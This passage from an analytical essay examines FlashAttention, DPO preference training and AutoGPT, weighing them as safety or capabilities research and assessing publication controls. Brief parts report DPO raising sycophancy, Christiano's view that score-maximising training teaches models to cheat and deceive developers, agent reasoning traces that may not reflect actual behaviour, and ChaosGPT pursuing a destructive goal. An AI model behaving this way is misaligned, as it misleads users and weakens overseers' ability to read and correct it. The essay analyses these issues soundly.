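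| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | Princeton, Georgia Tech, Meta, Nvidia, Colfax Research and Together AI | Works around the slow parts of Nvidia's Blackwell chips |

*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the algorithm for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Blackwell B200 multiplies matrices more than twice as fast as the earlier H100 but computes exponentials no faster. In one clock cycle, each processing unit can do 8,192 matrix operations but only 16 exponentials, so for a typical block the exponentials take as long as the multiplications, 1,024 cycles each. FlashAttention-4 computes some exponentials with polynomials on other arithmetic units and skips unnecessary corrections to the running softmax. It reached 1,613 trillion operations a second, 71% of the chip's maximum, and ran up to 1.3 times faster than version 9.13 of Nvidia's cuDNN library. Nvidia then put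 many of these techniques into cuDNN, which now performs about as well.

FlashAttention is one of the methods that Barnett traces in Llama 3. Developers have also built FlexAttention, a tool for writing new kinds of attention, on top of FlashAttention-4. This latest version is easier to modify than its predecessors because it is written in a form of Python. One program that took 55 seconds to prepare in version 3 takes 2.5 seconds in version 4, and Zadouri and colleagues report that people with a few months' experience of programming GPUs can add useful extensions.

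Companies are now improving on the published code. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026), written by two people at Meta and one at Colfax, reports an average gain of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 in one set of tests. *FLAMIA* (2026), from the Russian company Yandex, describes attention code for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. The 4-bit code began as a version of FlashAttention-4 that another research group, Hao AI Lab, had adapted and released.

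The table also shows that outside research would be hard to separate from industry research. The first version came from universities, but the fourth had authors at Meta and Nvidia and used computing time from Meta and xAI. A control on universities alone would have covered the 2022 paper but only part of the team behind the 2026 one.

### Whether faster code counts as progress

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* classes FlashAttention as an "optimization", meaning work that helps a particular set of chips run closer to its peak speed. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of peak speed. It buys more chips, has trouble connecting them and falls to 40%, and then its programmers get back to 60%. Counting the new chips as growth in computation and the programming as a 1.5-fold improvement in methods would count part of the same gain twice. According to the essay, such work matters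 for cost but cannot keep compounding, because no chip can run above 100% of its peak.

FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on Nvidia's B200 chip, and much of FlashAttention-4 deals with an imbalance that the B200 introduced. FlashAttention-4 reaches 71% of the chip's peak speed, so further work on the same calculation could make it at most 1.4 times faster. Using less precise numbers, as Yandex's code does, raises the peak, but only on chips that support them.

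The objection is weaker for the first version, because FlashAttention also made longer contexts practical. A faster chip with the same memory would still have run out of space for S and P. In the GPT-2 experiments, the longer context improved the model itself. The essay puts methods that allow long contexts in a separate category and describes them as probably very important, though its examples are other methods. FlashAttention belongs partly in both categories. Sanderson and colleagues measure gains by counting operations, so their measure captures neither the time saved nor the longer context.

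FlashAttention's gains have a ceiling, so it is less worrying than a method whose gains keep growing for anyone who wants to limit AI by limiting chips. It still matters, because a developer who cannot buy more chips can use it to get more work out of the ones it has.

### Who else was close

Nearly every part of FlashAttention was public before May 2022. Milakov and Gimelshein, then at Nvidia, published the running softmax in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018). Their version finds the maximum and the total in a single pass over the data, which made softmax up to 1.3 times faster. They applied it to the step in which a model chooses its next word, not to attention. They also suggested that joining softmax to the calculation before it would avoid another trip to memory, though they warned that this would be "more challenging", and FlashAttention does this for attention.

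In December 2021, Rabe and Staats at Google applied the same running correction to attention in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*, and also recomputed intermediate results in the backward pass. At 16,384 tokens, their method cut the extra memory 59-fold for running a model and 32-fold for the calculations used in training. But on Google's TPU chips, it was 13% slower than standard attention for running a model at that length and 35% slower for the training calculations. They later said this was partly because TPUs already balance arithmetic and memory speed for standard attention. On Nvidia's chips, according to Dao and colleagues, the Google method ran at about the same speed as standard attention or slightly slower, because it reduced memory use more than memory traffic.

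After releasing a first draft, Rabe and Staats learned that Jang and colleagues had already published part of the idea in 2019, for a different purpose and without public code. Two other programmers soon rewrote the Google method for other users.

Nvidia also had fast attention code for short texts, FMHA, which combined the steps of attention in one program. It handled at most 512 tokens and still wrote the attention weights to slow memory for the backward pass. Dao and colleagues built FlashAttention from this code, and an Nvidia engineer answered their questions about it. At 512 tokens, their version was only 5% faster than Nvidia's.

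By the spring of 2022, then, Nvidia had published the running softmax and had a combined program, while Google had published a way to compute exact attention without storing the full table. Someone still had to combine them to reduce traffic. That might have happened quickly, since FlashAttention appeared less than six months after the Google paper. But it might also have taken much longer, since Nvidia's suggestion had been public for four years and Rabe and Staats wrote that the community seemed to have "simply overlooked" their trick.

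Lack of hardware would have stopped few people. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the FlashAttention paper used 6.22 × 10²⁰ FLOP on hardware capable of about 2,540 trillion operations a second. At full speed, that hardware would finish them in less than three days. Hardware runs well below full speed in real training, and the paper's GPT-2 runs add up to about 63 days on eight A100s, but three-quarters of that time went to the older programs used for comparison.

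The discovery required even less compute than this, since a proof and some short timing tests are enough to check a method that gives an identical result. Barnett estimates 1.95 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the Google method, about one three-hundredth as much. A limit on the size of experiments could have prevented the long demonstrations without preventing the discovery of the method.

### What a reviewer could have foreseen, and what secrecy would have delayed

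A reviewer who read the paper in May 2022 could have predicted that developers would have little reason not to adopt the method, since it worked for transformers in general and didn't change their results. The reviewer could also have predicted that it would make training cheaper and long texts practical, and that it would help people with modest equipment, since the speedup on a consumer graphics card, the RTX 3090, was slightly larger than on the A100. Several US government bodies, including the Office of Naval Research, had helped fund the work, so a funder could have required such a review.

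A reviewer would have found it much harder to justify refusing publication. The experiments used ordinary web text, hospital notes, court cases and puzzles, none of which points to a particular danger. The only general objection was that cheaper training helps everyone who trains models, including people who might do harm, but that applies to almost any paper on efficiency. The reviewer also couldn't have known how far the method would spread, as ChatGPT's release was still six months away.

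If Dao and colleagues had kept everything secret, developers could still have used the Google method to save memory and work with longer contexts. Secrecy would mainly have delayed the two- to fourfold increase in attention speed that the group usually measured on the A100. The length of that delay is a matter of judgement. Nvidia had the expertise, much of the code and a commercial reason to make its chips look fast, which suggests months or perhaps a year or two. But nobody acted on the 2018 suggestion for four years, which is a reason not to assume the shortest delay.

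Dao and colleagues warned that each new version of attention needed considerable engineering in a low-level programming language. If they had published the paper without the code, companies with specialists could have written their own version from the equations, but many students and small firms would have had to wait for someone to share one.

A secret of this kind would probably be harder to keep now. In *AVO* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested successive versions of an attention program until they had one slightly faster than both FlashAttention-4 and cuDNN. This suggests that a company without many specialist programmers could now search for such improvements itself. It doesn't show that agents would have found FlashAttention from scratch, because the main solution was already public when they started.

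## DPO: a simpler way to train models on human preferences

Unlike FlashAttention, direct preference optimisation (DPO) changes how a model behaves. Six researchers at Stanford University published it in May 2023 in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). They offered it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI and Anthropic had used to build ChatGPT and Claude.

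### The older method

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is poor preparation for answering a question or refusing a dangerous request. RLHF adds three stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** Developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers.
2. **Reward modelling.** The model writes two answers to each prompt, and people pick the better one. Developers then train another network, the reward model, to give the chosen answers higher scores.
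3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the model to raise its scores.

The reward model relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, a person prefers the first with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change it.

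The reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from. Given free rein, the reinforcement learning stage may find strange text that scores highly and that no person would like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here x is the prompt and y is an answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the starting model. β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the model's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

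PPO takes a lot of computation and is hard to tune. It needs a reward model and usually a "value model" that predicts rewards. It also needs a steady supply of new answers from the model being trained, which are slow to generate. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that DPO needs none of the three.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues kept the goal of RLHF, reward minus penalty, and asked what the ideal model would look like. The derivation has five steps:

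1. For a given prompt, the best model is π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Z(x) is far too large a sum to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible answers of just ten tokens.
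3. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the model: r(x, y) = β · log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).
4. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels.
5. The probability of a person's choice now depends only on the model and its starting copy. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

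The resulting loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

L = −log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.

Earlier researchers knew the formula in step 1, and its proof is short. For any model π, reward minus penalty equals β · log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so π\* is the best choice. Rafailov and colleagues' contribution was to solve this formula for the reward and use the model itself as the reward model.

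Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as under the starting model. The rejected answer has a log-ratio of −1, so it is about 0.37 times as likely. The implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, the margin is 0.3, and the loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.55. The table compares this with other cases.

| Log-ratio, preferred answer | Log-ratio, rejected answer | Margin | Loss | Weight of the pair |
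|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| +20 | −10 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The weight sets how much each pair changes the model, and it shrinks once the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

The third row shows a weakness in DPO, because the loss is the same as in the second row even though both answers have become less likely than at the start. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), which tests preference training on speech models, points out that DPO doesn't require the preferred answer to become more likely. The lost probability must go to other answers, which may be ones no person has compared.

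### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, which were small even in 2023. In the simplest task, a version of GPT-2 completed film reviews and a classifier scored how positive they were. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO achieved the highest reward for any given amount of drift from the starting model. It even beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores.

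The next task was to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person, and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. When people compared summaries from the two methods, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. Two people judging the same pair agreed only 65% of the time, so the judgements were noisy. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

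For dialogue, the group used 170,000 conversations that Anthropic released. DPO matched or beat a procedure that needs much more computation, which generates 128 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The comparison with PPO was weak here, because the group could not find a prompt or setting that made a publicly available PPO model do better than Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model with no preference training.

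### PPO with better settings

Later studies found that PPO could do better than these experiments suggested. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, showed how much PPO's performance depends on tuning. On introductory programming problems, a basic version of PPO cut a model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. With larger batches and two other adjustments, PPO instead raised the rate to 44.4%. A research group without experience of PPO could easily have concluded that the algorithm itself was poor.

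Xu and colleagues also proved that the DPO loss allows solutions that RLHF rules out. Suppose the starting model gives two answers with equal probability and never gives a third, and the only data show that people prefer the first to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has probability zero, however the model divides the rest. The model may then give the first answer 10% of the time and the third, which no one has rated, 90%. RLHF rules this out because the penalty for the third answer would be infinite. The example is extreme, since real language models give almost every answer some tiny probability, but in a small simulation DPO also raised the probability of one unrated answer from 0.11 to 0.23.

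In dialogue, GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's better in 30%, with the rest tied. On hard programming contest problems, the model solved 15.2% before either treatment and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved none, and much of the code it wrote was meaningless.

Ivison and colleagues found a smaller gap when they trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on five datasets. PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher across 11 tests. Its largest lead was 2.9 points, in coding. The choice of data mattered much more, with average scores after DPO ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

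Given these results, DPO's main advantage is that it is easier to use. A lab with a well-tuned PPO system had little reason to switch, but a university or small company could now do preference training without building a PPO system.

### Variants and users

Researchers soon produced many variants. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) describes conservative DPO, which allows for mistaken labels. Its loss is (1 − ε) times the ordinary loss plus ε times the loss with the two answers swapped. In the earlier example, setting ε to 0.1 raises the loss from 0.55 to 0.58, and the model gains less from becoming very sure of any one label. SimPO drops the starting model and, according to *LOGO* (2024), uses the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the reward. Step-DPO compares single steps of an argument instead of whole answers, and *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025)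 says this improves long-form reasoning.

By March 2025, DPO had so many variants that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorted them into a taxonomy with four dimensions. New ones still appear, such as *PORT* (2026), which reweights individual tokens. A rule that named only DPO would have missed most of these variants.

Companies adopted DPO too. Xu and colleagues cite the French AI company Mistral as an early user. OpenAI now offers DPO as a service, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used it to retrain GPT-4.1 mini with 438 preference pairs made from 219 questions. Because OpenAI runs the training and keeps the weights, customers can use DPO on its closed models only under the terms it sets.

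In current open models, DPO is usually one stage among several. *EngGPT2* (2026) follows supervised fine-tuning with a DPO-type stage. *Thomson* (2026) uses two DPO stages before reinforcement learning, one for general preferences and one for long research tasks with tools, because DPO gives the model a head start at much lower cost.

The reinforcement learning that follows often uses checkable tasks, such as maths problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. For these tasks, a short script can calculate the reward, so developers need neither human judges nor a learned reward model. This removes one of DPO's original advantages over reinforcement learning, but DPO is still useful as a preparatory step that takes little compute.

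### Preference training without human preferences

The clearest evidence that DPO can improve a model's abilities comes from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) observe that developers had mostly used preference training to align models with human values, and that most open reasoning models left it out. They used DPO to make their reasoning model more capable.

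For each of 200,000 prompts, the "preferred" answer came from Qwen3 32B, a fairly strong Chinese model, and the "rejected" one came from Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model from the same family. No person compared the answers. Training on the contrast between strong and weak answers improved Olmo 3, whereas further imitation of the stronger model's answers made it worse. The table shows scores for the 32-billion-parameter version after each stage.

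| Test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO raised the programming score by 6.1 points but the safety score by only 0.5, although about 6% of its prompts concerned safety. It also made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions. Reinforcement learning, which many people would call capabilities work, later raised the safety score by more than 18 points, although its prompts covered maths, programming, instructions and general chat, with no separate safety category. For this model, the usual labels of DPO as safety work and reinforcement learning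 as capabilities work would have been wrong.

DPO can also increase sycophancy, the tendency to go along with users in order to please them, which safety researchers try to remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of sycophancy in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Preference pairs made from a strong and a weak model caused more sycophancy than pairs that a GPT model had judged.

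### Safety research or capabilities research?

One argument for calling DPO safety research is its purpose. Rafailov and colleagues wanted developers to be able to choose among a model's many possible behaviours, which they considered essential to building safe and controllable systems. DPO can serve that purpose. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, a model gave safe answers 41.6% of the time before preference training. DPO raised this to 55.4% with the original data, to 95.8% after further fine-tuning and careful filtering, and to 99.9% after four rounds with new answers. PPO reached 99.5% and kept the model more helpful, but it requires more skill and equipment. A small developer who can't run PPO may still be able to use DPO for some safety training.

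Another argument is that researchers need simple methods that work before they can study how those methods fail. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, makes this argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. DPO made such experiments affordable for universities. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, ran the DPO stage for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on eight GPUs.

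The case for calling DPO capabilities research is at least as strong. It achieves much of what RLHF does with less computation, which alone meets the definition used here. It also makes a model easier to sell, because customers pay for a system that does what they ask. The *Compendium of problems with RLHF* lists such side effects, which it calls "capabilities externalities", among the drawbacks of RLHF.

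People disagree about how large these side effects are. In the comments on Christiano's essay, one commenter credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and guessed that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion into AI. Christiano replied that ordinary fine-tuning on good conversations would have had much the same effect. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it as a conversational assistant and made it easy to use, at a time when people had not noticed how far models had improved. He guessed that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Neither could test these figures. The best available comparison of fine-tuning with RLHF was between two OpenAI models, one fine-tuned on highly rated answers and the next trained with PPO, but they may have differed in other ways too.

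Another comment on the essay argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers who worked on it achieved nothing, and if not, they sped up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner has both good and bad effects, which have to be weighed against each other. This seems right, and the balance is different for DPO than for RLHF. OpenAI and Anthropic already had working PPO systems by May 2023, so DPO probably did less to speed up the frontier than to help everyone else catch up in this one skill.

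Part of the difficulty is the word "alignment". A common definition is that an aligned system does what its programmer or user intends. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the programmer of a chess system intends it to win, so a stronger system is also better aligned. On this definition, almost any improvement to a product counts as alignment. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* accepts that alignment and capabilities research overlap, and encourages researchers to look for projects that advance both.

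A narrower definition would count only work that makes models less likely to cause harm. DPO doesn't fit that either, because the loss works the same way whichever answer the trainer marks as better. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can retrain it on other preferences, including ones that undo its safety training. DPO can also make a model less safe by accident. Ivison and colleagues started with a model that scored 91.8 on safety. DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data raised the score to 93.1, while DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots, cut it to 58.1. The volunteers apparently tended to prefer more toxic answers.

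### What a rule based on either label would have done

Suppose a rule in 2023 had restricted capabilities research but exempted safety research. Rafailov and colleagues could have claimed the exemption in good faith, since their paper was about human preferences and used Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. Two and a half years later, the Allen Institute could have used the published method to make a model better at programming. Such a rule would also give every author a reason to describe new training methods as alignment research.

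If the rule had covered any method that saves computation or makes models more useful, whatever its purpose, it would have covered DPO. ChatGPT and Claude would have been unaffected, because their developers already used PPO. But universities and small companies would have had to rely on supervised fine-tuning, build their own PPO systems or wait for another simple method.

If DPO had been kept secret, outside developers might not have waited long for it. The derivation takes about a page of algebra and no hardware, and it starts from a formula that was already public. Other researchers published two methods without reinforcement learning, RRHF and PRO, in the same year, but these were weaker substitutes. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue tests against the fine-tuned starting model, DPO won 53% of comparisons and lost 16%, PRO won 34% and lost 33%, and RRHF lost more often than it won. Secrecy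 could therefore have held back outside developers until someone else noticed that Z(x) cancels.

A reviewer could ignore the label and ask for measurements of how much the method improves safety and how much it improves everything else. For DPO, both depend on the data. The same loss raised or lowered the safety score in Ivison and colleagues' tests, and mostly raised maths and programming scores in Olmo 3. The 2023 paper did not test maths or programming, so a reviewer who relied on its results would have missed what later became an important use. A similar problem arises with interpretability research, which studies how models work inside, and with any treaty that forbids particular training methods.

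A reviewer can judge a particular dataset or a finished model much more easily than a general formula. OpenAI can refuse a customer's training data, and a developer can test a model's resistance to retraining before releasing its weights. These controls can block a harmful use of DPO without taking the method away from people who want to make their models safer. They stop working once the weights are public, because anyone can then retrain the model without permission.

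## AutoGPT: an independent developer's program for running a model as an agent

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of Significant Gravitas, a small software company in Edinburgh, wrote AutoGPT to run on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March 2023. AutoGPT involved no training and no new mathematics. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates the project's page on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to 16 March. DirectIndustry (2023) reproduces the Twitter post of 30 March in which Richards offered the program free to anyone who wanted to try it.

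AutoGPT spread very quickly, gaining 44,000 stars on GitHub in seven days, according to Xiao (2023) in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to follow. The total was 166,200 by September 2024, and Good First Issue's *Significant-Gravitas repositories* lists 184,310 in 2026. Richards's company raised $12 million from investors in October 2023.

### How the loop works

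A chatbot answers and then waits for a person to write again. AutoGPT instead sends the model a new request as soon as it has acted on the last reply:

1. The user names the agent and gives it a role and up to five goals.
2. The program assembles a prompt. The code in Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* shows its parts: constraints, a numbered list of commands, resources, advice on self-evaluation and a required format for the reply.
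3. GPT-4 replies with its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command.
4. The user approves the command, types feedback or stops the program. The user can also approve the next several commands in advance.
5. The program runs the command, which may search the web, read or write a file, or execute code.
6. The program stores the result, adds it to the next prompt and returns to step 3.

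*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) shows one step of a shopping task in a simulated shop stocked with over a million real Amazon products. The goal was to buy a pink two-pack of Niuta hair towels for under $20, and a search had just returned a page of products. GPT-4 replied that the first item matched and cost $4.99, and that it planned to click on the item, check the details and buy it. Its command was "click", followed by the product's code. The program then had to run the click and send GPT-4 a new prompt containing the product page. In this experiment, a smaller model also suggested going back to the search page, which GPT-4 rejected as unnecessary because it had already found the towels.

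### Loops, lost context and cost

Longer tasks often went wrong. The version of GPT-4 available to most people could take in at most about 8,000 tokens (some 6,000 words) at once, including the instructions, the history and the latest result. AutoGPT kept older material in a database and retrieved the passages most similar to the current step. If the search missed the record of an earlier attempt, the model might try the same thing again. Xiao describes users who left the program running overnight and found it still in a loop. He blames the short list of commands and GPT-4's limited ability to break a problem into parts that those commands could handle.

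Every step also cost money. Xiao assumed that each step used all 8,000 tokens, with 6,400 in the prompt at $0.03 per thousand and 1,600 in the reply at $0.06 per thousand. That comes to $0.288 a step, or $14.40 for a small task of 50 steps. The assumption is somewhat high, because early steps have little history to send. But AutoGPT could not save a successful series of steps for reuse, so a user who paid for a Christmas recipe would pay again for a Thanksgiving one.

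Errors also compound over long tasks. As a made-up example, suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It will finish a 50-step task about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 61% of the time. A modest improvement in the model can therefore make a useless agent useful without any change to the program around it.

### What the tests found

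Yang and colleagues tested AutoGPT with four models on 50 shopping tasks and on 134 text games about household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it on a countertop. They compared it with smaller models trained for each test.

| Model | Shopping tasks completed | Household games completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in AutoGPT | 24% | 48.5% |
| Claude in AutoGPT | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 in AutoGPT | 12% | 7.5% |
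| Vicuna, an open-weight model, in AutoGPT | 0% | 0% |
| Smaller model trained for the test | 22.7% | 30.6% |

GPT-4's lead in shopping is less than one task in 50, but its lead in the games is substantial. The differences between the models are larger still. Vicuna failed at shopping because it could not write replies in the format the program required.

A harder test, *GAIA*, appeared in November 2023. It contains 466 questions that are simple for a person with a web browser and some patience. One question is how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, which a person can find with a few searches on a government website.

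| | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with tools chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |

These percentages mean that AutoGPT answered about 22 of the 466 questions correctly, and GPT-4 alone about 20. The most popular agent program of 2023 added almost nothing to the model's score, and on Level 1 it took 40 times as long. The way AutoGPT worded and configured its requests may be partly to blame, because GPT-4 could do better with tools. It answered about 68 questions when a person picked suitable ones for it.

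*AutoGen* (2023), which introduced a rival system, also found it hard to make AutoGPT follow the rules of a set of browser tasks. On the project's page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, Richards called the program "just an experiment" and asked anyone who got it to work in a real business to share the results.

### How near the idea already was

AutoGPT's central loop was public five months before the program was. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Princeton University and Google, had a language model repeatedly write a thought, take an action and read the result. With an already trained model and only one or two worked examples in the prompt, this method beat systems trained specially for the tasks by 10 percentage points on a shopping game and 34 on a household game. The paper also reported a failure that would later frustrate AutoGPT's users, in which the model gets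 stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

Others were building similar projects at the same time. *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (Konwinski, 2023) listed nine by 19 April 2023, including AutoGPT, ReAct, Meta's Toolformer, the LangChain programming library and OpenAI's own plugins for ChatGPT. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, created BabyAGI. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) reports that he was new to GitHub and did not consider himself mainly a software developer. His first version planned tasks but could not carry them out, and other programmers soon added that ability.

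Richards released a convenient package with web access, files and memory at a time when anyone with a credit card could rent a model good enough to make such a package interesting. If Richards had kept it private, someone else would probably have released a similar one within weeks. The alternative might not have attracted as much attention, and the attention AutoGPT drew was its main contribution.

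### Christiano's case for sharing information about agents

Paul Christiano considered whether this kind of attention was harmful in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He wrote the essay at the request of ARC Evals, now called METR, a team that tests models for dangerous abilities. He argued for publishing test results, discussions of what agents can and cannot do, and even small improvements in agent design where these are hard to separate from the results. He did not recommend that anyone speed up the development of agents for the sake of safety.

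Part of the argument is that agents like AutoGPT are an unusually safe way to build a powerful system. Such an agent takes steps that a person can read, and the model chooses each one by predicting what a person would consider sensible. Nobody has trained it to maximise a measurable score, and that kind of training is how systems learn to cheat. Better agent programs would also let people reach a given level of ability with weaker models, which Christiano thinks are less likely to deceive their developers.

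Readable steps help only if someone reads them and they reflect what the model is doing. AutoGPT let users approve many steps in advance, and *GAIA* describes its output as much longer, denser and harder to interpret than GPT-4's. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct's success on the household games came from worked examples that closely resembled the task, not from the written thoughts. That study measured performance, so it doesn't show that the thoughts would hide a dangerous plan, but it makes them weaker evidence of why a model acts. Readable steps also don't restrain a user who wants to do harm. One person gave an AutoGPT agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, and it reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets.

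The larger problem for Christiano's premise is that agent skill has been moving from the program into the model, so the premise fits the agents of 2023 better than those of 2026. In an early example from 2022, Yao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,000 records of successful runs of the ReAct loop, and it beat every prompting method they tried on a model almost eight times its size. *AutoAct* (2024) likewise found that agents trained on such records did much better than prompted ones. Thomson's DPO stage for research tasks is a recent example. When developers reward a model for finishing a task, they bring back a measurable score, and AutoGPT had looked safe because it lacked one.

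Christiano also argued that delaying work on agents may only lead to a sudden jump in capabilities later. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and perhaps only millions on agents. If agents matter, a small investment later could produce that jump at a time when the underlying models were stronger. Early work on agents would use up the easy improvements and slow later progress.

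Suppose that work on agents speeds up AI by one day now but slows it by r days later, and that a later day is worth v present days for making AI safe. The work is worthwhile if r × v is greater than 1. Christiano guesses that r is about 0.5, with anything from 0 to 0.9 being reasonable, and that v is about 2 for technical safety work and higher for policy. With r at 0.5 and v at 2, the gain and loss cancel out. With r at 0.9, a later day needs to be worth only slightly more than a present one, and with r at 0 the work is never worthwhile.

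Others believe that r is negative, because early success attracts money and talent that speed up later progress. Christiano mentions this view and finds it unpersuasive, but AutoGPT's following and its investors show how this could happen. The GAIA results partly support the idea that models have unused ability, since hand-picked tools more than tripled GPT-4's score. But months of work by a large community of volunteers had put hardly any of that ability to use.

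Later agents did far better, and much of the improvement seems to come from the models. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-4.1 answered 50.3% of 165 GAIA questions correctly in one agent program and 49.7% in another, while Claude Opus 4 reached 64.8% in the second program. The choice of program still affected cost, with the two GPT-4.1 runs costing $110 and $74. On GAIA's own leaderboard, the best overall score in June 2026 was 93.36%, slightly above the 92% that people scored in the original study. If a general agent program makes so little difference once models are good, withholding AutoGPT would have led to only a small jump in ability later. The worry that unused ability will build up applies better to agent training, where a company can raise its spending quickly.

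Finally, Christiano holds that information about what models can do improves people's understanding more than it speeds up progress. The people pushing hardest for progress already know what the models can do, whereas governments and the public do not. Christiano's "wild guess" is that the benefits are five to ten times the harms. AutoGPT only partly supports this view. Its release alone misled many people, and Xiao complained that the excitement rested on a shallow understanding. Tests corrected this, and they were possible because the code was public. The GAIA team could record exactly which version of AutoGPT it ran, while ChatGPT's plugins kept changing or disappearing, so nobody can repeat the plugin part of the study.

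A reader of the essay proposed a rule that would keep methods for training base models private but allow sharing of test results and ways of getting more out of finished models. The rule would have allowed AutoGPT and probably DPO, and restricted FlashAttention. It is harder to apply now that a record of an agent's successful steps can be used to train the next model.

### Control through access to the model

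Controls on publishing papers could not have stopped AutoGPT, because Richards did not write a paper about it. By the time Yang and colleagues published their measurements in June 2023, the program already had a huge following. Richards had no lab to review the program before release, and even the 2025 draft treaty does not restrict research on prompting. GitHub could have removed the project's page, but by September 2024 its users had made almost 44,000 copies of the project.

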